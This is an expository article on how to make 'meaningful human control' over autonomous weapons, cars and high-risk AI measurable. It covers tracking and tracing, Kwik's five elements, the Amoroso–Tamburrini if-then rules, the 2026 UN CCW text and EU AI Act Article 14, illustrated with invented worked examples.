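# Making human control over autonomous systems measurable

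## What it means to operationalise human control

Meaningful human control is a standard for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that carry out a task with little or no human help once started, such as a missile that picks its own target, a car that holds its lane, or software that sorts job applications. People meet the standard when they can still shape what the system does and can fairly answer for the result, even if nobody is steering at that moment. The phrase began in arms control and has since spread to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing emergencies, describes meaningful human control as the principal ethical and legal strategy for keeping people responsible for what such systems do.

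The standard of human control has no agreed test. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar, but it does not specify how quickly they must do so or how often they may fail. Operationalising a concept supplies such a test by defining what to observe or measure and a rule for judging from the results whether the concept applies. Doctors operationalise fever with a thermometer and a cut-off of about 38 °C. Human control is harder to operationalise, partly because people disagree about what it is.

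### The phrase and its vagueness

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British NGO that works on legal controls over weapons. Article 36 was criticising its own government. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, which is plainly not enough, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little. The group therefore wanted meaningful control over each individual attack. At a minimum, the operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, start the attack by a positive action, and be accountable for what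 follows.

By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Much of the phrase's appeal was its looseness. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that the phrase gave governments a common language whatever their technical knowledge. It also observed that humanitarian law already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) acknowledged that the particulars had been left open to foster agreement. They traced the idea to two premises. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" whenever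 a computer prompts it, without understanding why, is not substantively in control. A diplomat can accept both premises and still have no view on how much control between these extremes is enough.

The parties to the UN weapons convention endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further.

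An engineer has to settle the particulars that "meaningful human control" leaves open. UNIDIR noted that speakers were using the phrase for control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack, and each of these has to be measured differently. Obvious criteria can also be wrong. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and processors, yet Horowitz and Scharre count that pilot as having meaningful control, so seeing the target cannot be the test. They warned that without a clear definition the term could become an "empty platitude". Roff and Moyes conceded that designers had not agreed on what form of control to build in. Years later, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) still cited critics who said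 the concept was ill-defined, ignored operational context and gave designers too little concrete guidance.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" in military use, arguing that it seems paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit their capacity in order to satisfy a control requirement. This is a fair objection about how much capacity is worth giving up for control. Measurement cannot settle that question, but it would at least show what is gained in return.

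### Responsibility gaps, tracking and tracing

Most of the philosophical work starts from a worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which a system causes harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes avoiding such gaps to be the purpose of the concept of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an example in which nobody acts maliciously. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. When it hits the wrong people, neither group has both understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for its use, and being responsible requires both.

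In the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory by counting the machine as part of the mechanism, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature and not with the humidity. The standard example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

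The example matters for measurement because the classifier's record was perfect. Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different, so a log of good outcomes cannot establish it. Testing for tracking requires varying those conditions and observing whether the system's behaviour changes with them.

Tracing is the condition that a system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. For example, a drunk driver is in no state to make responsible choices at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. With an autonomous system, responsibility may trace back to a designer or a commander instead of an operator. In the example of the programmers and commanders, it traces back to no one, because the theory requires the same person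 to have both kinds of understanding.

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control without anyone operating it, because the relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks information or real options. The account also does not test whether a system is good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is guilty. A measure built on tracking and tracing should therefore give that attack a high score, so the score cannot be read as an ethics rating.

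### Why automation levels do not settle the matter

SAE J3016, a taxonomy widely used in the car industry, has a scale from level 0 to level 5 that looks like a measure of control. Up to level 2, the human is driving and must constantly supervise the support features. From level 3 upward, the human is not driving while the automation is engaged, although at level 3 the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. A system that steers continuously to hold the lane and does nothing else is level 1.

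These levels divide the work of driving between the driver and the car. At level 3 they assign the takeover to the driver, but they don't specify whether a driver who has spent twenty minutes reading email can perform it. People are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods in case it fails. A driver can therefore be blamed for missing a cue that hardly anyone would have caught, a position known as the "moral crumple zone". Two cars at the same level may differ greatly in how manageable the takeover is, if one warns the driver ten seconds ahead and the other only two.

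Human control does not fall steadily as a vehicle's autonomy level rises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful control if road designers gave it a separate lane. The lane would not change the vehicle's autonomy level. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reject any single ordered scale of autonomy for related reasons, including that such a scale lacks context and does not account for differences in function.

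### From a concept to a verdict

Social scientists have spent decades measuring concepts that can't be measured directly, such as democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out the standard steps. Researchers start with a background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word, and narrow it to a systematized concept, usually an explicit definition. They then use the definition to choose indicators, which are observable quantities or answers that serve as signs of one part of the concept, and apply the indicators to cases to produce scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the same scheme to the evaluation of AI systems and stressed that the definition must also specify how several indicators combine. Human control also needs a decision rule as a further step, because a regulator or a safety engineer has to say yes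 or no.

Here is an invented case. A manufacturer wants to show that "the driver is in control of a lane-keeping system".

Human control has several dimensions. The driver might need to be able to intervene, to understand when the system is likely to fail, and to accept that they are still responsible for the driving. The car might also need to follow the driver's plans, for instance by not resisting a deliberate swerve around a pothole. The manufacturer picks the ability to intervene because it is the easiest to test. That choice leaves out most of tracing and nearly all of tracking.

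The indicator is reaction time, measured from when the steering assistance fails to when the driver first moves the wheel. This assumes that a prompt movement is likely to be effective. A driver who jerks the wheel the wrong way after 0.8 seconds scores better on this indicator than one who corrects smoothly after 1.2 seconds.

To measure this, the manufacturer puts ten drivers in a simulator and triggers a fault. Their times in seconds are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.6. Unlike drivers on a commute they have already made dozens of times that winter, they know they are being tested, have been at the wheel for 15 minutes, and face a single fault.

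The decision rule needs a threshold, which can be calculated with simple geometry. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side. If the fault leaves it pointing one degree off course at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it drifts sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or about 0.52 metres per second, and reaches the line after 0.85 / 0.52 ≈ 1.6 seconds. The driver must therefore react within 1.6 seconds. If the fault turns the car by only half a degree, the limit doubles to 3.2 seconds, so the threshold depends mostly on which fault the engineers chose. The 1.6-second limit is also too lenient, because a driver who first touches the wheel at 1.6 seconds is already crossing the line.

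The rule must also specify how to judge the ten drivers' times together. The mean is 1.5 seconds and the median is 1.25, so the system passes on either measure. Eight of the ten drivers are fast enough, so the system passes if the rule requires eight and fails if it requires nine. With the looser limit of 3.2 seconds, nine are fast enough, but the system still fails if the rule requires all ten, because one driver took 3.6 seconds. Since the same data can pass or fail depending on the rule, a company that chooses the rule after seeing the results can usually get the answer it wants.

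Including the neglected dimensions raises the problem of how to combine them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers a weighted score for state control over cyber weapons, with weights of 0.25 for understanding the system, 0.25 for predicting it, 0.30 for being able to override it, 0.10 for having time to intervene and 0.10 for auditing it afterwards. The paper presents these weights as illustrative and reports finding no published study that had elicited weights for such a set. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and the score is a plain weighted sum, a weapon that is perfect except that nobody has any time to intervene scores 0.90, even though nobody could use the override in time. Taking the lowest dimension as the total would give the same weapon a score of zero. A weighted sum assumes that strength in one dimension makes up for weakness in another, which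 is often false for control.

### Validity, reliability and scales

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Reaction time is a flawed measure of human control because a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex at every warning light gets an excellent score. In the weapons debate, advocates of meaningful control refused to count pressing a button by reflex as control. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that validity is a matter of degree and must be supported with several kinds of evidence. They also show how a plausible proxy can mislead, using the example of American health programmes that selected patients by predicted care costs as a proxy for care needs. The programmes enrolled too few Black patients, because Black patients had incurred lower costs than other patients with the same needs.

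One way to check a measure of human control is to compare it with other measures of the same concept. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' behavioural data with questionnaires on how much they felt in control. Agreement would mildly support both measures. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a driver may feel in control without being in control, and in that case both measures are working correctly.

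Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or someone else applies it. If one driver reacts in 1.1 seconds on Monday and 2.4 on Thursday, we can learn little about that driver from a single test. If two experts rate the same driver's understanding of the system at 2 and at 5 on a five-point scale, the rating depends more on the expert than on the driver. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be the wrong one, since reaction time can be measured consistently whether or not it has anything to do with control.

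Some disputes about measures are really disputes about the concept. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disagreements over mathematical definitions of fairness are about values, and that framing them mathematically excludes the people with the most at stake. The same could easily happen with human control. Passengers and crash victims may have views on whether a driver must understand a lane-keeping system in order to control it, and reaction-time data cannot answer that question. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down before anyone builds the instrument, so that non-engineers can object to it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) locates validity problems in the gaps between the steps of measurement, such as when someone applies an American definition of toxic speech to a system in Britain. Applying a threshold set on an empty motorway to city streets would be the same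 mistake.

The type of scale also limits which statistics are appropriate. When an expert rates a driver's understanding from 1 to 5 on an ordinal scale, a 4 is higher than a 3, but by an unspecified amount. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, as they do with reaction time, where the difference between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds is the same as between 2.0 and 2.5. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, the median suits ordinal data and the arithmetic mean requires at least an interval scale.

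When ratings are ordinal, the choice of numeric labels can change which design has the higher mean. Suppose three experts rate design A at 2, 2 and 5, and design B at 3, 3 and 2. A has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.67. But the labels mark only an order, so the experts could equally have labelled the top grade 3.5 instead of 5, and the one below it 3.25 instead of 4. A's mean would then be 2.5, below B's. B has the higher median, 3 to 2, under either labelling. Expert ratings of control are nearly always ordinal, so their means deserve some suspicion.

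### What the measures are for

Researchers at Delft University of Technology, who have done much of the work of turning tracking and tracing into measures for automated driving, accept that these measures will never fully capture the concepts. In their view, notions such as responsibility and responsiveness to reasons were not made to be quantified and will always be partly qualitative. They still want criteria that are as close to measurable as possible.

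One use is evaluating an existing or proposed system. A rough ordinal rating may be enough for this, because the aim is to find where a design has overlooked human responsibility, and a low score for the driver's understanding points to such a gap. The other use is designing a new system, which needs a finer measure that can show whether a change in the warning signal or the training has helped. Validity also matters more in design, because engineers will work to whatever number they are given. The manufacturer in the invented case could meet its 1.6 seconds by making the steering wheel vibrate hard at every fault, which would shorten reaction times without teaching drivers anything more about when the system fails.

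## Criteria drawn from law and policy texts

One way to find criteria for human control is to collect what governments, lawyers and campaigners have written about it and look for common ground. These criteria have a political advantage, because the people who would have to accept them wrote the source texts. But they can't be more exact than those texts, and diplomats often choose vague words on purpose.

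### Kwik's five elements

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik starts from the idea that rival lists of requirements for human control over weapons differ less than they seem to. Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, each published a list of five. Both lists included predictable and reliable technology, knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, and accountability, but only Article 36's included transparent technology. Kwik thought it unworkable to reconcile dozens of such lists point by point, and looked for broader themes instead.

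Kwik drew on statements, reports and papers from 2013 to 2021 by states, international organisations, NGOs and individual authors. A text qualified if it stated or implied that some condition contributes to meaningful human control or is necessary for it. Kwik gave every text equal weight, so a law professor's blog post counted as much as a statement by the United States.

Kwik sorted the conditions using six categories from a 2020 report by Amanda Musco Eklund: control of the context, understanding of the system, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability. Kwik merged or split categories where the conditions fit poorly, which left five. Kwik also searched the texts for phrases, such as "would require" and "will affect", that described one element as leading to another.

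Awareness is the commander's knowledge of how the weapon works, the area, and how the two will interact, including how the enemy may interfere. Weaponeering, in military usage, means choosing the means of attack, and here it covers deciding whether to use the autonomous weapon at all. Context control means the limits placed on the weapon once the commander has chosen it, such as permitted target types, boundaries in space and time, precautions like closing a road, and possibly a live link through which an operator can watch and intervene. Predictability is the commander's ability to foresee what the weapon will do, and accountability means that someone can fairly be held responsible for the result.

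The elements have a fixed order, which follows the military targeting process. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on it. Awareness and the limits make prediction possible, and all of these contribute to accountability. Kwik therefore treats predictability and accountability as goals that a commander reaches through the other three elements.

This gives Kwik an answer to the responsibility gap. Blame normally requires both knowledge and a causal contribution. A commander gains the knowledge through awareness and prediction, and contributes causally by choosing the weapon and setting its limits. A commander who has done all this cannot claim in defence that the machine decided.

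The framework is useful evidence of what people in the debate mean by control, but it is weaker than it looks. The sources quote one another, so an idea that appears in ten of them may have a single origin. Kwik reports no second coder, so the reliability of the sorting is unknown. One peer reviewer complained that only the synthesis was new, which seems harsh given that synthesis was the aim. Another suspected that Kwik underestimated how opaque AI systems are. This criticism is more serious because awareness comes first in the chain and the later elements depend on it.

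The method also has trouble where sources contradict each other. According to some, a human must take part in real time, while according to others the law does not require it. Kwik kept real-time participation in the framework but warned that opinions differ. Leaving this question open is a problem for anyone building a measure, because the answer determines whether a weapon that nobody can recall after launch can pass.

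### The elements applied to one attack

In a hypothetical deployment, a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted radar somewhere in a valley six kilometres long and four wide. She has a drone that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on the source without further human approval. A farm road crosses the valley, and the morning's surveillance showed a civilian vehicle entering every 20 minutes on average.

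She has trained on the drone and knows that it recognises radars well but cannot detect people standing beside one. The drone has no live link, and her pictures of the valley are three hours old. She considers artillery, but she doesn't know exactly where the radar is, so she chooses the drone. She confines it to the western half of the valley, restricts it to the radar's frequency band and cuts the flight from 40 minutes to 10.

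The shorter flight makes the outcome easier to predict. If vehicles arrive at random, on average one every 20 minutes, the chance that none enters the valley is e^(−40/20), or about 14%, during a 40-minute flight and e^(−10/20), or about 61%, during a 10-minute flight. A vehicle in the valley is still unlikely to be next to the radar when the drone hits the radar. Finally, she signs an order that records what she knew and the limits she set.

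Kwik sets no thresholds and does not discuss inspectors. The table shows what an inspector could plausibly check in this case and what would still require judgement.

| Element | What an inspector could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Training records, the age of the pictures, her answers to questions about the drone | How much understanding is enough, and how old the pictures may be |
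| Weaponeering | A written record of the alternatives and her reasons for rejecting them | Whether she was really free to refuse the drone |
| Context control | The limits she entered, and the drone's log of where and how long it flew | How tight the limits must be, and whether a live link is compulsory |
| Predictability | Her forecasts over many flights, compared with the results | What rate of error is tolerable |
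| Accountability | A signed order with her name and the information she had | Whether a court would find knowledge and fault |

Context control is the easiest element to inspect, because the drone's log records the relevant numbers. Inspectors may therefore be tempted to use it as a substitute for the other four elements, much as the manufacturer of the lane-keeping system settled for measuring reaction time. Awareness is harder to inspect, since a training certificate may show little more than attendance. A better test would describe ten situations from the drone's trials and ask the commander what the drone did in each. An inspector could score her answers to see whether she can predict the weapon's behavior. A single flight cannot test predictability, because a forecast of 61% is compatible with either outcome.

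The inspector would also need a rule for combining the elements, and Kwik's sources conflict on what it should be. Citing a chapter by Mark Roorda on NATO targeting, Kwik writes that a commander who understands a weapon poorly can compensate by restricting it more tightly, so a short flight would make up for weak awareness. But Kwik also cites earlier work with Tom van Engers, according to which a weapon too opaque to understand cannot lawfully be used at all, so awareness is a minimum requirement that no restriction can replace. The same deployment could therefore pass under one rule and fail under the other. Kwik leaves questions of degree to later legal work, including how much transparency states must design into weapons and how much reconnaissance the law demands.

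### Rules that depend on the weapon and its setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single form of control suits every weapon, and propose if-then rules that assign a required form to each kind of use. In their view, every form must ensure that someone can prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, that someone meets the conditions for criminal responsibility, and that a human makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

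The "if" part of a rule covers three groups of properties:

- What the weapon is for: attack or defence, a target chosen in advance or one that turns up, people or unoccupied objects.
- Where it operates, and above all whether civilians may be present.
- How it works, with particular attention to features that make it less predictable, such as loitering, learned behaviour and swarming.

The "then" part selects one of five levels, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A higher number means less human control:

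1. A human selects the target and starts every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 amount to denied autonomy, because the weapon never makes the choice. Level 4 is supervised autonomy. "Boxed autonomy" describes a weapon at level 5 that people have confined in advance to a certain area and time.

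Every weapon must operate at level 1 or 2 by default, but states can agree on exceptions. For example, a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming shells may operate at level 4 in a sufficiently structured setting. A weapon that attacks people may operate at level 3 in places like deserts or the high seas, provided no civilians are there. A human must still approve the target, partly to check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Boxed autonomy is enough only if the box is so small and the time so short that the operator still reliably chooses the target.

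The British Brimstone missile shows where Amoroso and Tamburrini draw that line. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has marked. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted, but the missile selects which one to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not make it an exception. They note that an early version with only this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target by laser. By contrast, a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks counts as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a human has already identified the targets.

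The commander's drone would fail under these rules. Its purpose is offensive, it searches for a target whose position nobody knows, the truck probably has a crew, the valley has civilian traffic, and the drone loiters. No exception fits, so the default applies and a human must select the target. Her training, her ten-minute limit and her signed order make no difference, although all three would count in her favour under Kwik's framework. The two sets of criteria draw on largely the same arguments but disagree because they treat the live link differently. Kwik records a dispute about it, while Amoroso and Tamburrini take a side.

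The if-then rules have an advantage for inspectors, who can use them to reach a verdict on any weapon because the default covers those that states have not discussed. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the ICRC's own proposal, which would ban weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, for lacking such a default. Inspectors can also check most of the "what" and "how" properties in a weapon's design documents and orders. They cannot check there whether an environment is "sufficiently structured", and two inspectors could easily disagree about a valley with one farm road.

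The levels specify the form of control but indicate little about its quality. A person who approves every target in half a second satisfies level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require that the machine present understandable information and explain its suggestions, and that operators learn its limits in training. They warn that people over-trust machines more when their only role is to override decisions already made, which is the role level 4 gives them. The added requirements raise the same questions about awareness that Kwik left open, and the if-then rules do not answer them either.

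### Letting a team set the pass mark

*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, suggests an iterative procedure for writing criteria case by case. A team of legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers and NGOs, all with a mandate to decide, first assesses the risks of unintentional harm from one system in one context. The team then writes down the mission's goals and the values at stake, and decides whether to turn them into a "harm model", which may be a simple set of rules or a mathematical function that the machine can use.

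Next the team tests the system in many situations, for instance in simulation. If unintentional harm stays below the level the team considers acceptable, the system can go into use, with periodic checks afterwards. Otherwise, the team goes back and revises.

This is closer to a measurement than anything in Kwik, because it compares a result with a limit. It also varies the situations, as a test for tracking must. But it measures harm, and a weapon could cause very little harm even if nobody understands the weapon or is accountable for it. The team also sets its own limit, and the position paper acknowledges that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should.

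The paper's example shows how broad its idea of control is. Small drones carrying grenades are approaching a UN compound while refugees walk towards it from a nearby village. The commander is using a live picture from her own drone to shoot down only the drones that are not above the refugees. When the picture fails, she could keep shooting blind or stop, but she switches the defence system to fully automatic. The system avoids shooting drones above people but is less accurate than a skilled operator.

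Elands and colleagues count this as responsible use because people set the system's values beforehand, an arrangement they call "human-before-the-loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably object because a crowd of refugees is not a structured setting and fully automatic operation is level 5, even though the weapon is defensive and shoots at objects. The commander's choice may still be the best of the three available to her. But Elands and colleagues also require the operator to take over whenever the situation falls outside what the system's model covers, and an operator who has just lost her view of the refugees is poorly placed to notice when that happens, let alone take over.

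### Certification instead of control

The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 against searching for criteria of human control at all. People also make targeting errors, especially when tired or rushed, so requiring a human in the decision does not guarantee a better one. She thought it would be more useful to certify weapons and their operators. Regulators would check that the weapon performs well enough in tests and that its operators have shown they know when to use it.

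This appeals to anyone who wants numbers. Error rates under stated conditions are much easier to measure than awareness, and other safety-critical fields already rely on certification. But a certificate covers only the conditions of the test, and war produces conditions that nobody tested. The drone in the invented case might be certified to recognise radars 99 times out of 100, and we still wouldn't know how it would classify a tractor parked beside one. Error rates also don't establish who is responsible for the errors.

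Certification can be part of tracing, the link back to a responsible person, so the two approaches are less opposed than the objection suggests. An official who signs a certificate can be that person if the official has understood the test results, and an operator's licence can record that the operator has understood them too. This would also work for systems other than weapons, which matters for frameworks such as the one in Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), whose principles apply to autonomous systems of any kind. Certification is still not sufficient, because a certified weapon with a certified operator can be under nobody's control if a commander sends it somewhere the certificate doesn't cover.

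### The weapons text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted by consensus a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument should be binding. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict.

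The order of the words can affect whether the control has to be human. The group's draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2026), had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which suggests that a person exercises both. The new wording, "control and human judgment", can mean that only the judgement has to be human, so a time limit or a software boundary may count as control. The debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates understood the difference. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase was easy to read as ongoing human control over the system. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of control. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercise the control.

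In the same debate, Singapore raised a measurement problem with a proposal that would have required people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore called this impossible to operationalise for air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Amoroso and Tamburrini handle this case with an exception for purely defensive weapons. Without exceptions, a general text has to be loose enough to fit air defence, which makes it loose for all other weapons as well.

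The draft listed concrete measures, including limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC defended them partly by pointing out that they set no maximum area or time, and that some required only that a user *can* impose a limit, whether or not the user does. Under that wording, an inspector could verify that a drone has a flight-time setting, but a commander who left it at nine hours would still have met the requirement. Despite this leniency, Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations.

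The final negotiations removed more of the terms an inspector could have used. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Engineers have long tested reliability, and predictability is one of Kwik's five elements. The chair's summary does mention a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That could support a test like the ten trial situations, but somebody would have to write it and set the pass mark.

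States can also read the phrase very differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said just before the adoption that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase. It added that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, which is close to the boxed autonomy that Amoroso and Tamburrini reject. Russia said the following week that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. If they do, two governments could inspect the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have applied the text.

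The report's most testable wording concerns which weapons it covers. Paragraph 25 describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The chair stressed that what matters is a system's capabilities, regardless of its designers' purpose, and a trial can establish those capabilities. ICRC (2026) had called the draft of this paragraph workable. The lawyer Aurel Sari is more doubtful in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, one sensor may find the target, another computer may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. An inspector could then struggle to identify which equipment makes up the weapon, even before asking who controls it.

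The report went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

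A binding text would not guarantee evidence of compliance. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. Records such as drone logs and commanders' signed orders would belong to the army whose conduct is in question. For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini would include transparency duties and verification procedures in any treaty. Without them, even a precise criterion would be hard for an outsider to apply.

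### Article 14 and the standards behind it

Civilian law has got further, at least in listing what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
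- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers therefore have to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

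The Act does not set a test for any of the five abilities. Stopping comes closest to having one, because machine builders already have an international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850. That standard suits a robot arm better than recruitment software, where pressing stop halts the ranking of applicants but does nothing for those the software has already rejected. It is unclear what a "safe state" would be for them.

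It is easier to show that a system has an override function than to show that employees are free to use it. A manager may, for example, demand an explanation every time an employee overrides the system. The Act partly addresses this problem by separately requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector could read the overseers' job description and count how often they disagree with the system. A count of zero would be suspicious, although it could also mean that the system is very good.

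Questions about real outputs, much like the commander's ten situations, could test both understanding and interpretation. Automation bias needs a different test, because an overseer who can define it may still be prone to it. A tester could insert known errors into the overseer's work, count how many the overseer misses, and score the results using signal detection theory. The Act does not require such a test or set an acceptable miss rate. Read literally, it requires only that overseers remain aware of the tendency, so a provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen.

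One part of Article 14 does set a number. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. An inspector can check that two people confirmed the match, but whether the second person examined it or simply agreed with the first is as hard to establish as everything else on the list.

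The EU usually fills such gaps by having standards bodies write the technical detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act, including on human oversight. Their joint committee on AI put oversight in a draft with logging and transparency. Once the EU recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply, so whatever test it contains becomes the working definition of oversight for much of the market. The work ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the postponement.

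ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, addresses a related subject, the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state and move it into another, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to verify all this. Engineers can time and count these things, and they would improve on the bare requirement of a stop button. But the specification is a general framework and sets no maximum handover time for a car or a hospital. ISO's vocabulary for AI also defines controllability as allowing "a human or another external agent" to intervene, so a system that only another computer can stop counts as fully controllable.

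## Criteria drawn from the philosophy of responsibility

Controllability does not help close a responsibility gap if a second computer can count as the controller, because nobody can hold a computer responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, find the same fault in a model from traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. On their reading of this model, anyone or anything controls a car if the car responds to it at one of these levels. Autopilot software would then control a car whenever the wheels followed its commands, and a passenger would control it just by picking the destination.

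The tracking and tracing conditions are stricter, but the philosophers who proposed them did not say how to check them. Several studies, most from Delft, break the two conditions into smaller parts. Because these parts come from a theory of responsibility, they can be more demanding than any terms diplomats would agree to.

### The proximity scale

To test for tracking, an assessor first needs a list of the relevant people and their reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order the list by how closely each reason influences what the system does. Intentions, such as braking or turning right, are at the proximal end and typically belong to a driver. Plans, such as getting home, are further away. Norms and values are at the distal end and typically belong to governments and society.

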